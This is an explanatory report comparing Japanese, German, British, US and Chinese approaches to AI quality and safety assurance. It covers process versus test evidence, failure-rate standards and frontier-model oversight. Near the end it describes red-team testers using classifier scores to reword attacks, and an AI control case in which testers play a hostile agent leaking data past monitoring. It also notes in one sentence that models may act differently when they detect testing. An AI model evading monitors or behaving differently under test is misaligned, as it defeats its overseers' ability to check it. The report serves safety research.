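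The hospital's original limit is easier to test. Ten unread messages in 1,000 is a rate of 1 per cent, so 300 urgent messages in a row with none left unread would be enough to show that a service meets it. But a service that only just met the limit would pass this test about one time in 20. With the second nurse, only two messages a year would stay unread, and the chance of passing would rise to about 55 per cent. A service generally has to be much better than the limit to prove that it meets it.

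### How rare must a failure be under IEC 61508?

The safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 show how reliable engineers require other safety equipment to be. The standard has one scale for functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions used more often. The last column of the table below applies the rule of three to the second scale.

| SIL | Needed at most once a year: highest chance of failing when needed | Needed more often: highest rate of dangerous failures | Running time without failure needed to show the hourly rate |
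|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

An urgent message reaches the hospital about every nine hours, so the scale for dangerous failures per hour applies. Ten unread messages a year is one every 876 hours. If each counted as a dangerous failure, the rate would be more than 100 times the limit for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

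AIST numbers its upper levels to match the SILs but does not attach these failure rates to them. A developer can therefore meet every requirement for AISL 1 without showing that the component fails less than once in 100,000 hours. Leaving out the rates is realistic, given how long a test would take, but it means that AISL 1 and SIL 1 are not equal evidence of safety.

Testing alone cannot show that a system's failures will be extremely rare. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses the example of flight control software that should fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The paper shows that if a program has run without failure for some period, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failure is only about even. A year without failure therefore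 supports modest confidence in one more year, but is far too little evidence to support the same confidence in a thousand years.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar products and the use of several independently written versions of a program, but found none that could close so large a gap. Running many copies at once helps, but the copies must work in realistic conditions, and nobody can be sure that the test conditions include the rare event that matters. Their argument allows testing for the hospital's limit of 1 in 100, but rules out claiming from tests alone that a system will almost never cause a catastrophe.

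### Who bears the risk, and do they have a say?

At the hospital, patients bear most of the remaining risk under all five rules. They might die, while the hospital and its supplier risk a lawsuit or a loss of reputation. None of the rules gives an individual patient a vote on the limit, but some give the public more influence than others.

British policy comes closest to giving people a say in advance. HSE wants its decisions to reflect society's values, and consults the public on new rules. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* also tells decision makers to "take explicit steps to involve the public". Consultation can change the result. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, HSE's parent body proposed licences for companies that run adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low. The public supported stricter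 control than that risk alone would have justified, and the rules took effect in 1996. But this kind of consultation concerns national policy, so it would not automatically give the hospital's patients a voice in choosing the sorting service.

In *Kalkar*, citizens had a say through the politicians they elected. Elected legislators and EU governments also adopted the AI Act, but they let each provider decide how much risk may remain in its product. The Act's preamble encourages providers to involve outside stakeholders when relevant, but gives those stakeholders no right to refuse the result.

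In the US, NIST says that an organisation's leaders can determine its risk tolerance. NIST also asks for documentation of residual risk. This can help a patient who can choose another hospital or telephone instead, but it is of little use to someone who has no alternative or is too ill to read it.

AIST normally puts society's demands ahead of business aims, so the public can influence Japanese developers through law and changing expectations. The developers and the service provider still choose the level for a particular product.

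In China, the authorities choose which risks to assess and set the pass mark. Companies that helped draft the standard had more direct influence than most users. The public can complain once a service is running, and the provider's monitoring staff must collect and analyse the complaints. This may improve later answers, but too late to help a patient who has already followed bad advice.

A safety measure can also move risk from one group to another. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a factory that stores a dangerous substance in drums instead of a large tank. This makes neighbours safer but puts the workers who handle the drums in more danger, and the company must subtract that added risk from the benefit. The hospital would face the same problem if its second evening nurse came from the telephone helpline. Patients who sent messages would be safer, but those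 who called might wait longer. Before choosing a limit, the hospital could ask both groups what delay they would accept. It could also let anyone who distrusts the software ask for a nurse to read their message first.

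## Does a good process show that a system is safe, or do test results?

Once the hospital has set a limit of ten unread urgent messages a year, it needs evidence that the service will stay within it. That evidence can come from process assurance, outcome assurance or both, and safety engineers have long disagreed about which deserves more weight.

### What settles the verdict

All five approaches call for both kinds of evidence:

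| Approach | Process evidence | Outcome evidence | What settles the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: AIST | B-3: records of data sources and labelling | C-1: correct answers on test data, against a pass mark set in advance | Whether developers did the work for the product's level |
| Germany: Fraunhofer | Descriptions of processes, such as a monthly check | Test reports, compared with the criteria | A reasoned judgement on all the evidence |
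| UK: AMLAS | Stage 3: a log of decisions about the data | Stage 5: results on hidden test data | Whether the argument stands up to criticism |
| US: NIST | Govern 1.3: a procedure for deciding how much risk management a system needs | Measure 2.6: a demonstration that the system is safe | The managers' decision under Manage 1.1 |
| China: GB/T 45654 | Appendix B: checks on records, rules and staff | Main text: at least 90 per cent of answers free of listed risks | The pass marks, then officials' own tests |

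The differences matter most when the records are good but the results are poor. Under AIST's guideline, a team at AIPL 1 that misses its performance target still complies if it made its best effort. At AIPL 2, the same miss could breach the contract. A German assessor can accept a shortfall if the developers show that a conflict between dimensions made it unavoidable. An American manager can approve the service if the result lies within a tolerance the organisation chose itself. In China, a chatbot fails if 12 per cent of its answers are bad, however good its provider's records are. Good records are compulsory there too, so a high score alone is not enough.

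Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who study regulation, distinguish rules that target a firm's technology, its performance or its management. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) uses similar categories. Prescriptive rules specify the technology or procedure a firm must use. Performance-based rules set a result and let the firm choose how to reach it. Management-based rules require a firm to assess its own risks, plan how to manage them and follow the plan.

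China's 90 per cent mark is a performance rule, while its requirement to update blocked keywords weekly is a prescriptive one. NIST's Govern function and ISO/IEC 42001 resemble management rules, although both are voluntary. The Fraunhofer catalogue is harder to classify. *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, 2023) singles it out for adding technical methods to process measures, and the catalogue's users must meet numerical criteria. But developers propose those numbers themselves, so an assessor is largely judging how well they planned. The same is often true of AMLAS. Only the Chinese standard has an outside authority set both what to measure and the pass mark.

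### The case for process

The argument for relying on a good process has three premises:

1. Some failures are too rare for tests to rule out.
2. Careful work prevents faults that nobody thought to test for.
3. An outsider can tell from the evidence whether the work was careful.

The statistics support the claim about rare failures, since the hospital would need three years of urgent messages without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. But this does not show that process evidence can fill the gap left by testing, and Littlewood and Strigini found no evidence besides testing that could do so for extremely rare failures. A good process may add useful confidence when the target is more modest.

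There is good reason to think that careful work catches unforeseen faults. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents involving software usually come from flawed requirements. A program can reliably meet every requirement and still be dangerous, and tests based on those requirements will not reveal the problem.

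Suppose the hospital's model correctly marks a message as urgent just before the end of a shift. The nurses' screen then clears for the next shift, as its designers intended. Nobody sees the message, even though the model and the screen have both passed their tests. A person can find this fault before it harms someone only by thinking about how the parts work together.

Leveson describes how analysts used her method, STPA, to look for ways a new missile defence system might launch a missile by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios, every component was working as intended. This is good evidence that analysis can find faults that tests of single components miss. But it comes from the inventor of the method, and nobody compared the result with what testing the whole system would have found with the same effort.

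### Do certified organisations have better results?

The remaining premise is the most doubtful, because an outsider usually sees only records of the work. Researchers have tested something close to it by comparing certified organisations with similar uncertified ones. Many of these studies count injuries to workers.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that requires certain procedures but not a low injury rate. Using certification data from 1995 to 2016 and official injury records for American workplaces, they compared the change in injury and illness cases at certified sites with the change at similar uncertified ones. They estimate that certification reduced these cases by 20 per cent. They found that workplaces that sought a certificate were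 already safer than others, so simply comparing the two groups would have exaggerated the benefit.

A similar study in the Canadian province of Alberta, *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018), found a smaller and less clear effect. Certified firms had 14 per cent fewer injuries that kept someone off work, but only 3 per cent fewer disabling injuries, a wider category that includes injuries after which people keep working on lighter duties. Some firms had apparently found easier work for injured people instead of preventing the injuries. Either approach could help certified firms earn a discount of up to 20 per cent on their insurance premiums, because both reduce the cost of claims.

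Certification had little or no effect on injuries at Alberta's smallest employers, whose audit scores clustered near 100 per cent. Outsiders can learn little from an audit when almost everyone scores that high. McLeod and colleagues also warn that certification may not have caused the lower injury rates, even at larger firms.

Good general management may do little for safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted the standard were far more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

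In South Africa, companies in a voluntary scheme that awards up to five stars for safety management had fewer fatal and permanently disabling injuries than manufacturing in general. Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, also found that companies with more stars had fewer of these injuries. Part of this link arises because the rating takes account of past injuries. A company with 100 workers could earn five stars only if it had no more than about one disabling incident a year. Hedlund reports some evidence that companies with poor attitudes to safety deceived their auditors. He also cites a 1995 public inquiry, which noted that very large disasters continued at highly rated mines.

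These studies suggest that certification often goes with somewhat better results and may partly cause them, but they are weak support for relying on certification alone. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that management-based strategies deserve more attention but are unlikely to work reliably enough to be society's main approach to environmental protection.

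The figures may not apply to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 appeared only in December 2023, so any study of its effects has at most three years of certificates to examine, compared with more than 20 in the OHSAS study. The NIST framework is harder to study because there is no certificate, and organisations may adopt only parts of it. A researcher would also need a count of the harm that AI systems do, like the counts of workplace injuries that governments and insurers keep. The hospital can treat a supplier's certificate as a mildly encouraging sign, but should not assume it means 20 per cent fewer missed messages.

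### When the paperwork is good and the product is not

One argument for judging outcomes is that an organisation can produce all the right documents for a bad product. The best-known example is an RAF Nimrod aircraft that was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. It had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the document was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers" (quoted in Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

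The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety". He listed faults including excessive length, outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that looked only at process.

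Supporters of outcome assurance can fairly cite Nimrod as evidence that extensive safety documentation proves little. But people also assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which is outcome evidence. A rare danger like the fire risk can exist despite a good record, and Haddon-Cave thought that careful analysis would have found this one. So the case also supports a good process, as long as somebody checks that people are following it.

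Two trials of the Fraunhofer catalogue show how documents and tests can give different impressions of the same AI system. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes a trial on a program that recognises emotions in faces. The program was part of an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. Its developers had moved on, so the researchers worked mainly from published documents. They could not certify the program, partly because nobody had defined which groups of people to compare for fairness. They found the catalogue thorough but slow to use. It concentrates on documents, without any direct examination of code, and some of its questions nearly repeat each other.

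Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, then rebuilt the program so that they could test and improve it. The main figure in its records was an accuracy of about 54 per cent. The new tests showed that its average confidence score was only about 27 per cent, when 25 per cent would mean that it rated all four emotions equally likely. The program was right far more often than chance, but users could hardly rely on its confidence score to decide which answers to trust.

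The team added pictures, recorded the apparent age, gender and race of the people in them, and built a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent, above the team's minimum of 60 per cent. Average confidence rose to 79 per cent, which is higher than the accuracy, so the program may now be overconfident. The program passed the fairness assessment even though its accuracy for people aged 70 and over was only 46 per cent, compared with more than 68 per cent for younger people. Autischer and colleagues accepted this because they could not find more pictures of older people, who were not the installation's main audience.

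That decision may be reasonable for an art installation. At the hospital in the earlier example, where patients over 75 send 600 of the 1,000 urgent messages, a similar gap would be disastrous. The trial was also a limited test of the catalogue, because the team assessed its own work and, for lack of time, covered only two of the four dimensions it had rated as medium risk.

Still, the catalogue's questions led the team to look for faults that the accuracy figure did not show. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) similarly reports that assessments with the catalogue required a lot of documentation but could reveal missing documents and unclear boundaries, which developers could then fix.

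### Do tests measure what they claim to?

Test results have their own version of the paperwork problem, because a test can measure the wrong thing very precisely. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability or property that it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, assessed it for 445 benchmarks for language models. The benchmarks came from articles at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed them. They found that:

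- 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, often for properties such as harmlessness;
- 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to;
- fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks;
- 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Without a measure of uncertainty, a reader cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. The choice of questions can also make scores misleading. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

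The exact percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review covers research benchmarks, which people use to compare models, not tests of one product for one job. The hospital's test is much more closely linked to its purpose. If nurses have carefully labelled a fresh sample of real messages, the share of urgent ones that the model finds is almost exactly what the hospital wants to know.

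Test scores may be a poor basis for regulating general-purpose AI. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) classes the British approach as performance-based and warns that such an approach could have catastrophic results, partly because AI has no accepted benchmarks. The Chinese standard avoids vague definitions by listing 31 risks, but a high score doesn't show that a system is safe from other risks. Test results may also mislead if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently in use.

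### Leveson and the defenders of safety cases

An AMLAS argument can combine process and test evidence, which should help to make up for the weaknesses of each. Leveson doubts that such arguments work, objecting in her slides that people can construct one for any system, safe or not. Because of *confirmation bias*, people who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that fits. She concludes that nobody should certify a system based on an argument for its safety.

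Leveson also writes that the Nimrod investigation mainly blamed the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave's published criticism is narrower. He blamed a badly prepared safety case and recommended calling such documents "Risk Cases" to remind their writers to look for danger.

Researchers at the University of York, where AMLAS comes from, accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, reject the claim that people always write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found this bias extremely difficult or even impossible to avoid.

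Habli and colleagues also concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. They point out that few safety activities have better evidence, because accidents are rare and nobody will pay to develop the same system twice in different ways. They think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in which settings. Their argument is fair and applies equally to STPA, but it leaves a regulator with little evidence for choosing between the two.

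Hawkins agrees that some teams write safety cases too late and treat them as paperwork, and he wants to improve how they are written. Under his method, developers stop after each step of the argument and look for ways it might be wrong. A *rebuttal* is evidence that a claim is false, while an *undercutting* challenge shows that the reasons given do not support it. Suppose the hospital claims that nurses find 80 per cent of the urgent messages that the model misses. A new count that gives only 60 per cent would rebut the claim. Evidence that the original figure came from a week when the nurses knew somebody was checking their work would undercut it.

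This directly addresses confirmation bias, although developers may still prefer challenges they can easily answer. Hawkins also requires an independent reviewer, who has less reason to prefer easy ones. Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump but does not compare it with other methods, so its effect on safety is still unknown.

### Using process evidence to support a test

Hawkins also separates two kinds of argument. A *risk argument* contains only claims about the system and how it controls each hazard. A *confidence argument* gives reasons to believe the evidence, such as the quality of a process or the competence of staff. People often mix the two, which he thinks produces long, rambling documents in which readers lose sight of the danger.

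At the hospital, the claim that the model finds 95 per cent of urgent messages belongs in the risk argument. The fact that two nurses checked every test label belongs in the confidence argument, because it is a reason to believe the test result but does not itself show that the model finds urgent messages.

This gives the hospital a sensible way to handle a conflict between the two kinds of evidence. If a sound test shows that the model finds only 85 per cent of urgent messages, the service has missed its target, however good its records are. If the model scores 97 per cent but nobody checked the labels, the service may still be good enough, but the hospital should have nurses check the labels and then score the model again before relying on the result.

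The hospital has to rely more on analysis and on the design of the whole service for dangers too rare to test. A hazard review might show that two messages arriving in the same second could have their patients' names swapped. Tests might never reveal this, but the hospital could have the software check the name against the patient's number before a nurse replies.

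## Do the differences reflect national philosophies?

National character might explain why the five countries give different weight to process and to test results. On this view, the Japanese build quality in step by step, Germans classify and document, the British argue the case for a system, Americans let companies decide, and Chinese officials set tests.

Miyake (2025), in *AIセーフティ・AIマネジメントを取り巻く国際標準と世界情勢*, makes a similar comparison of government policies. Miyake, an engineer at Sumitomo Electric on secondment to AIST, describes each government's approach in a line or two. The US promotes industry and leaves safety to departments and companies. The UK regulates in stages, Europe relies on law, China puts national security and state control first, and Japan supports businesses with guidelines instead of strict laws. But policies can change quickly. Miyake notes that the NIST framework was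 part of a government-wide system under President Biden, while under President Trump each department handles its own AI risks. Because the US approach changed with the administration, it may not reflect a national philosophy.

There are at least three other possible explanations:

- **Different jobs.** A method for engineers will differ from a guide for managers, whoever writes it.
- **Different authors.** A research institute can only recommend a test, while a regulator can keep a product off the market for failing one.
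- **Building or buying.** Most leading foundation models come from the US and China. Firms elsewhere mostly buy them, so they may need less guidance on training data and more on testing.

Comparing documents from the same country helps separate these explanations. If national philosophy matters most, Japanese documents should resemble each other even when they serve different purposes. If purpose matters most, a Japanese guide for managers should resemble an American one.

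### Japan's other guideline

QA4AI is a Japanese consortium that started in 2018, the same year as AIST's project. According to *QA for the Better* (徳, 2025), the consortium began because industry had no clear answer on how to assure the quality of AI products. It publishes a guideline and updates it at least once a year.

Teams that use the QA4AI guideline work through checklists on five subjects: data, the model, the whole system, the speed of the development process, and the customer's expectations. 込山 and 向山 compared this list with AIST's. They connect the last two subjects with a basic difficulty of machine learning. Developers can seldom promise a level of quality in advance, so they need to reach an understanding with the customer at the start and make improvements quickly afterwards.

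At the hospital, a team following AIST's guideline would choose a safety level and look up the work that level requires. A team following QA4AI's would also check whether the nurses expected the model to catch every urgent message, and how quickly the team could retrain the model if a new drug brought new side effects.

The AIST and QA4AI guidelines also treat tests differently. Oiwa's *Quality Management for Machine Learning Systems* calls AIST's method "process-based". For chatbots, QA4AI lists 12 things to evaluate and suggests public benchmarks for several, such as TriviaQA for factual knowledge and RealToxicityPrompts for harmful language. So Japan has produced influential guidance both on process and on specific tests.

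Oiwa's reason for departing from ordinary quality control is technical rather than cultural, and would apply equally in Germany or the US. Engineers cannot deal with the risks of machine learning one at a time, because a change that reduces one risk often undoes the countermeasure for another.

Japanese organisations treat the two guidelines as complementary. AIQMI, an industry group hosted by AIST, refers readers to QA4AI's guideline for evaluation criteria. A document on plant safety from FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster agency, cites both. JDLA (2021), a handbook from the Japan Deep Learning Association, helps AI start-ups and their customers agree in a contract on what quality to promise, which neither guideline does.

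### American pass marks and Chinese management rules

NIST lets organisations choose their own numerical thresholds, but other American authorities set some themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, does so for integrated continuous glucose monitors, which estimate blood sugar through a sensor under the skin. Makers must show with 95 per cent confidence that more than 87 per cent of readings fall within 20 per cent of the blood glucose value. This is stricter in one respect than China's 90 per cent mark for chatbots, because makers must allow for chance variation in the sample.

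US vehicle rules also specify required results. Under the 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, as first issued, a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour. The maker can use a learned component or any other technology to achieve this. The US also has its own standard for safety cases, UL 4600, which covers self-driving vehicles and similar products, so American engineers write structured safety arguments like the British ones.

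According to Miyake, the White House told government departments in a 2025 memorandum to stop using "high-impact" AI that cannot meet requirements for safety, security and resilience. A private hospital that follows NIST's framework has much more freedom.

China has a management standard as well as a test-based one. The management standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), is based on ISO/IEC 42001.

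Each country therefore has at least two approaches:

| Country | Approach compared so far | Another approach in the same country |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AIST: more work at higher levels of risk | QA4AI: checklists and benchmarks |
| Germany | Fraunhofer: a judgement on one application | German BSI: an audit of a provider's controls |
| UK | AMLAS: an argument about one component | UKAS: accreditation of bodies that certify management systems |
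| US | NIST: results that each organisation defines for itself | FDA: a numerical pass mark for glucose monitors |
| China | GB/T 45654: a pass mark for chatbots | GB/T 45081: requirements for managing AI |

The apparent national styles depend heavily on which document represents each country. If the comparison had used the documents in the right-hand column, the US would have seemed to emphasize fixed pass marks, and China would have seemed to emphasize good management.

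### How well do the other explanations work?

The documents differ mainly because they serve different purposes. In a 2024 presentation, AIST arranged documents from several countries in layers, from broad principles and laws down to techniques for improving quality. It said its own guideline is meant to help AI developers, who struggle to reassure customers, face unlimited blame when something goes wrong, and cannot show that careful work is worth paying for. Levels and records help with all three problems, because a developer can agree on a level with the customer and later prove that it did the work. NIST's users are mostly managing their own risks, so they have less need for such an agreement.

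Japan also has a closer equivalent of NIST's framework, the government's AI Guidelines for Business. According to Miyake, they refer readers to AIST's guidelines for technical detail. Japan thus has separate documents for managers and engineers.

The type of organization that wrote a document explains whether its numerical requirements can be enforced. The FDA and China's internet regulator can keep a product off the market, whereas NIST cannot ban one. But the type of organization doesn't explain the form a document takes. AIST, Fraunhofer and the University of York are all research bodies, yet AIST produced a set of levels, Fraunhofer a catalogue and York a method of argument.

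Whether a country builds or buys foundation models only partly explains how it assures their quality. The US and China both build them, yet NIST sets no pass marks and the Chinese standard does. The distinction is more useful for comparing companies than countries. Hospitals in Ohio and Osaka that buy a model have much the same problem, which is why NIST's framework has a subcategory on monitoring pre-trained models.

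Guidance from one Japanese institute, AIST, changed because its readers' position in the supply chain changed. In 2024 AIST said its existing guideline could not be applied to generative AI, partly because the longer supply chain made it hard for one firm to take responsibility for everything. AIST then wrote its 2025 guideline for firms that build on foundation models.

### International standards bring the countries closer

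All five countries have access to the same management standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, *Information technology*, 2023). INCITS (2024), the American committee for information technology standards, adopted it unchanged. Japan published it as JIS Q 42001 in August 2025, after review by a committee whose chair works at AIST. European standards bodies have adopted it as a European standard. The German and British national standards bodies are members and publish European standards in their own countries.

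This agreement covers how to manage AI much more than how to test it. The ISO/IEC 42000 series follows the model of the older 27000 series on information security. Miyake points out that the newer series lacks a counterpart to ISO/IEC 27005, which sets out how to analyse and treat security risks. Users therefore learn that they must assess risks, but have to work out what to do case by case.

Europe has also found that it needs a more specific standard than ISO/IEC 42001. EN 18286 is the quality management standard for the EU AI Act, and iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a related standard.

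Two other projects deal with technical matters:

- **Data quality.** The ISO/IEC 5259 series has five parts, on terms, measures, management, process and governance. 込山 and 向山 want its measures to follow the data qualities in an older standard, ISO/IEC 25012. AIST's requirements for valid data already draw on that standard, so Japanese developers would find much of the series familiar. AIST's ideas of coverage and uniformity have no equivalent in ISO/IEC 25012.
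- **Functional safety.** ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers the use of AI in safety functions. Japan supplied the editor, and AIST contributed its scheme of internal qualities. Work has begun on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

The second project shows that a national document can influence an international one, which other countries may then adopt. If this makes German and Japanese practice more alike, it will be partly because German engineers are using ideas from AIST.

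Chinese and European standards bodies also work together. A Chinese-led report on AI standards (呼, 杨 and colleagues, 2025) lists a contributor from the British Standards Institution and another from a European project in China. But Miyake finds it unclear how far China's AI laws take account of international standards. A country can adopt a shared management standard and still keep its own rules on content.

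### What a crosswalk shows, and what it hides

A *crosswalk* is a table that matches parts of one framework with parts of another, which saves work for a company that must use both. If the hospital had already documented its monitoring under NIST's framework, it could look up where the same records would help in Japan.

NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares the NIST framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business on 39 topics. It lists "No differences noted" for 33 of them, including risk tolerance, safety and testing. The differences on the other six are mostly small. For example, NIST emphasises retiring an AI system safely, while the Japanese guidelines emphasise telling the people affected.

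This is good evidence that two guides for managers can be very similar even when they come from different countries. It is not direct evidence about AIST's engineering guideline, which the crosswalk does not cover. According to a footnote, the verdict means only that nobody identified a major conceptual difference, so one may still exist.

A companion document, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, compares terms and shows that the Japanese guidelines do not define validation, explainability, interpretability or privacy, all of which NIST defines. The other crosswalk lists no differences on validity, explainability or privacy. Both can be correct, because two texts can cover the same topic even if only one defines it.

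The topics in *Crosswalk 2* come from NIST's Playbook, so an idea that appears only in the Japanese guidelines may not have a row. *Crosswalk 1* lists fair competition and innovation among the Japanese principles that NIST does not define, and neither is a topic in *Crosswalk 2*.

A match also shows little about how strict the two texts are. On risk tolerance, the crosswalk matches seven NIST subcategories with a single section of a Japanese appendix. Someone could also match China's 90 per cent pass mark with Measure 2.5, under which an organisation demonstrates that its system is valid and reliable. Both concern test results, but only the Chinese text sets a minimum score.

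NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* warns that neither text in a crosswalk necessarily covers everything in the other. The page lists crosswalks with guidance from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but none with a Chinese, German or British framework. People may be more likely to write a crosswalk when they expect a good match, so the published ones probably exaggerate how much countries agree. Crosswalks also go out of date. Japan has since issued version 1.2 of its guidelines, dated 31 March 2026, and NIST is revising its framework.

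### Which differences remain?

It is not true that each country always prefers either process or outcome assurance. A single American pass mark disproves the idea that Americans always leave the numbers to companies. Each country could still tend towards one kind, but to test this, researchers would need to count all the important guidance in each country instead of choosing a few examples.

Two differences hold up better.

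The Chinese standard is the only document compared here that begins its list of risks with subversion and harm to the national image. This reflects China's political system, but it concerns what providers must prevent, not whether tests are better evidence of quality than careful work. A government with other priorities could use the same method to test medical advice.

**Professional traditions.** York's method, AMLAS, grew out of British safety cases, and Fraunhofer's ratings come from a German method for IT security. Authors tend to start from what their colleagues already know. These traditions also spread between countries. The US standard UL 4600 requires a safety case, and a Swedish team used AMLAS for its pedestrian detector. AIST borrowed its upper safety levels from an international standard, so its method is less distinctively Japanese than it may seem.

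Five cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion than this. Suppose each country had chosen between process and outcome assurance by tossing a coin. An explanation that sorts the countries into two groups, such as builders and buyers, would fit all five one time in 16. With four explanations that each sorted the countries differently, the chance that at least one fit all five would be one in four. The countries also influence each other through shared standards, so they provide less evidence than five independent cases would.

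China is especially hard to interpret because, in this comparison, it is the only country whose main document covers public chatbots, supports a content regulator and sets a national pass mark. Comparing it with the other four cannot show which of these facts explains the rest. Comparing rules that do the same job in all five countries, such as those for automatic braking or glucose monitors, would be more informative. If the Chinese rules still relied more on tests than the American ones, the case for a national philosophy would be stronger.

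## What oversight of frontier models does each country have?

Most of the documents compared so far help people judge an AI product in a known setting. A *frontier model*, meaning a foundation model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, also creates dangers that have little to do with any one customer's purpose. It might help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or it might act in ways its developers cannot control. Governments examine these models under separate arrangements. As of December 2026 they were:

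| Country | Who examines models | By what right | When | For which dangers | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Companies' consent | Often before release | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control | No |
| US | A centre within NIST, and the National Security Agency (NSA) | Companies' consent | Before and after release | Mainly cyberattacks, also weapons | No, but the government has used export controls to do so |
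| Germany | European Commission | EU law | Mostly from release onwards | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | It can have a model withdrawn from the EU market |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Companies' consent | At no fixed point | A broad list, from harmful output to data quality | No |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Binding regulation | Before public launch | Mainly forbidden content | Yes, by not accepting a filing |

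### The UK: skilled testers without legal powers

The UK founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. But the institute has no legal right to see a model, so each company decides whether and when testing starts.

Testers can learn more when a company cooperates. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company showed British and American government testers the scores from its *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. A tester who sees only a refusal cannot tell whether an attack nearly worked, but one who sees the scores can reword the request and check whether it is getting closer.

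The AI Security Institute needs no permission to test *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, a dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model could appear in an open-weight model within about half a year, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

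The institute's researchers have also worked with outside colleagues on safety cases for frontier models, which so far are templates and sketches. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. Developers list the ways an attacker might use the model, choose test tasks to represent each one, and show that the model fails them. The argument depends on testers trying hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and it no longer holds once the model passes the tests.

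*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that does have dangerous abilities. In its example, an imaginary company uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that the agent could not leak secret data. A team of testers plays a hostile model and tries to get data past the company's monitoring. If the team fails, the company argues that a real attempt would fail too. This argument assumes that the testers attack at least as cleverly as the model would, an assumption that becomes harder to defend as models improve.

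Both arguments, like York's AMLAS, come from British safety engineering, but they start from what a model could do, whereas AMLAS starts from a known use. The institute's testing is separate from the government's roadmap for private assessors.

### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

No British law requires a developer to submit a model for testing. In July 2024 the government promised to legislate for the most powerful models, but it has not done so. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of any definition of acceptable risk, any duty to report incidents and any power to halt deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. A legal power would matter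 most in such a disagreement, because a developer that agreed with the institute could hold the model back voluntarily.

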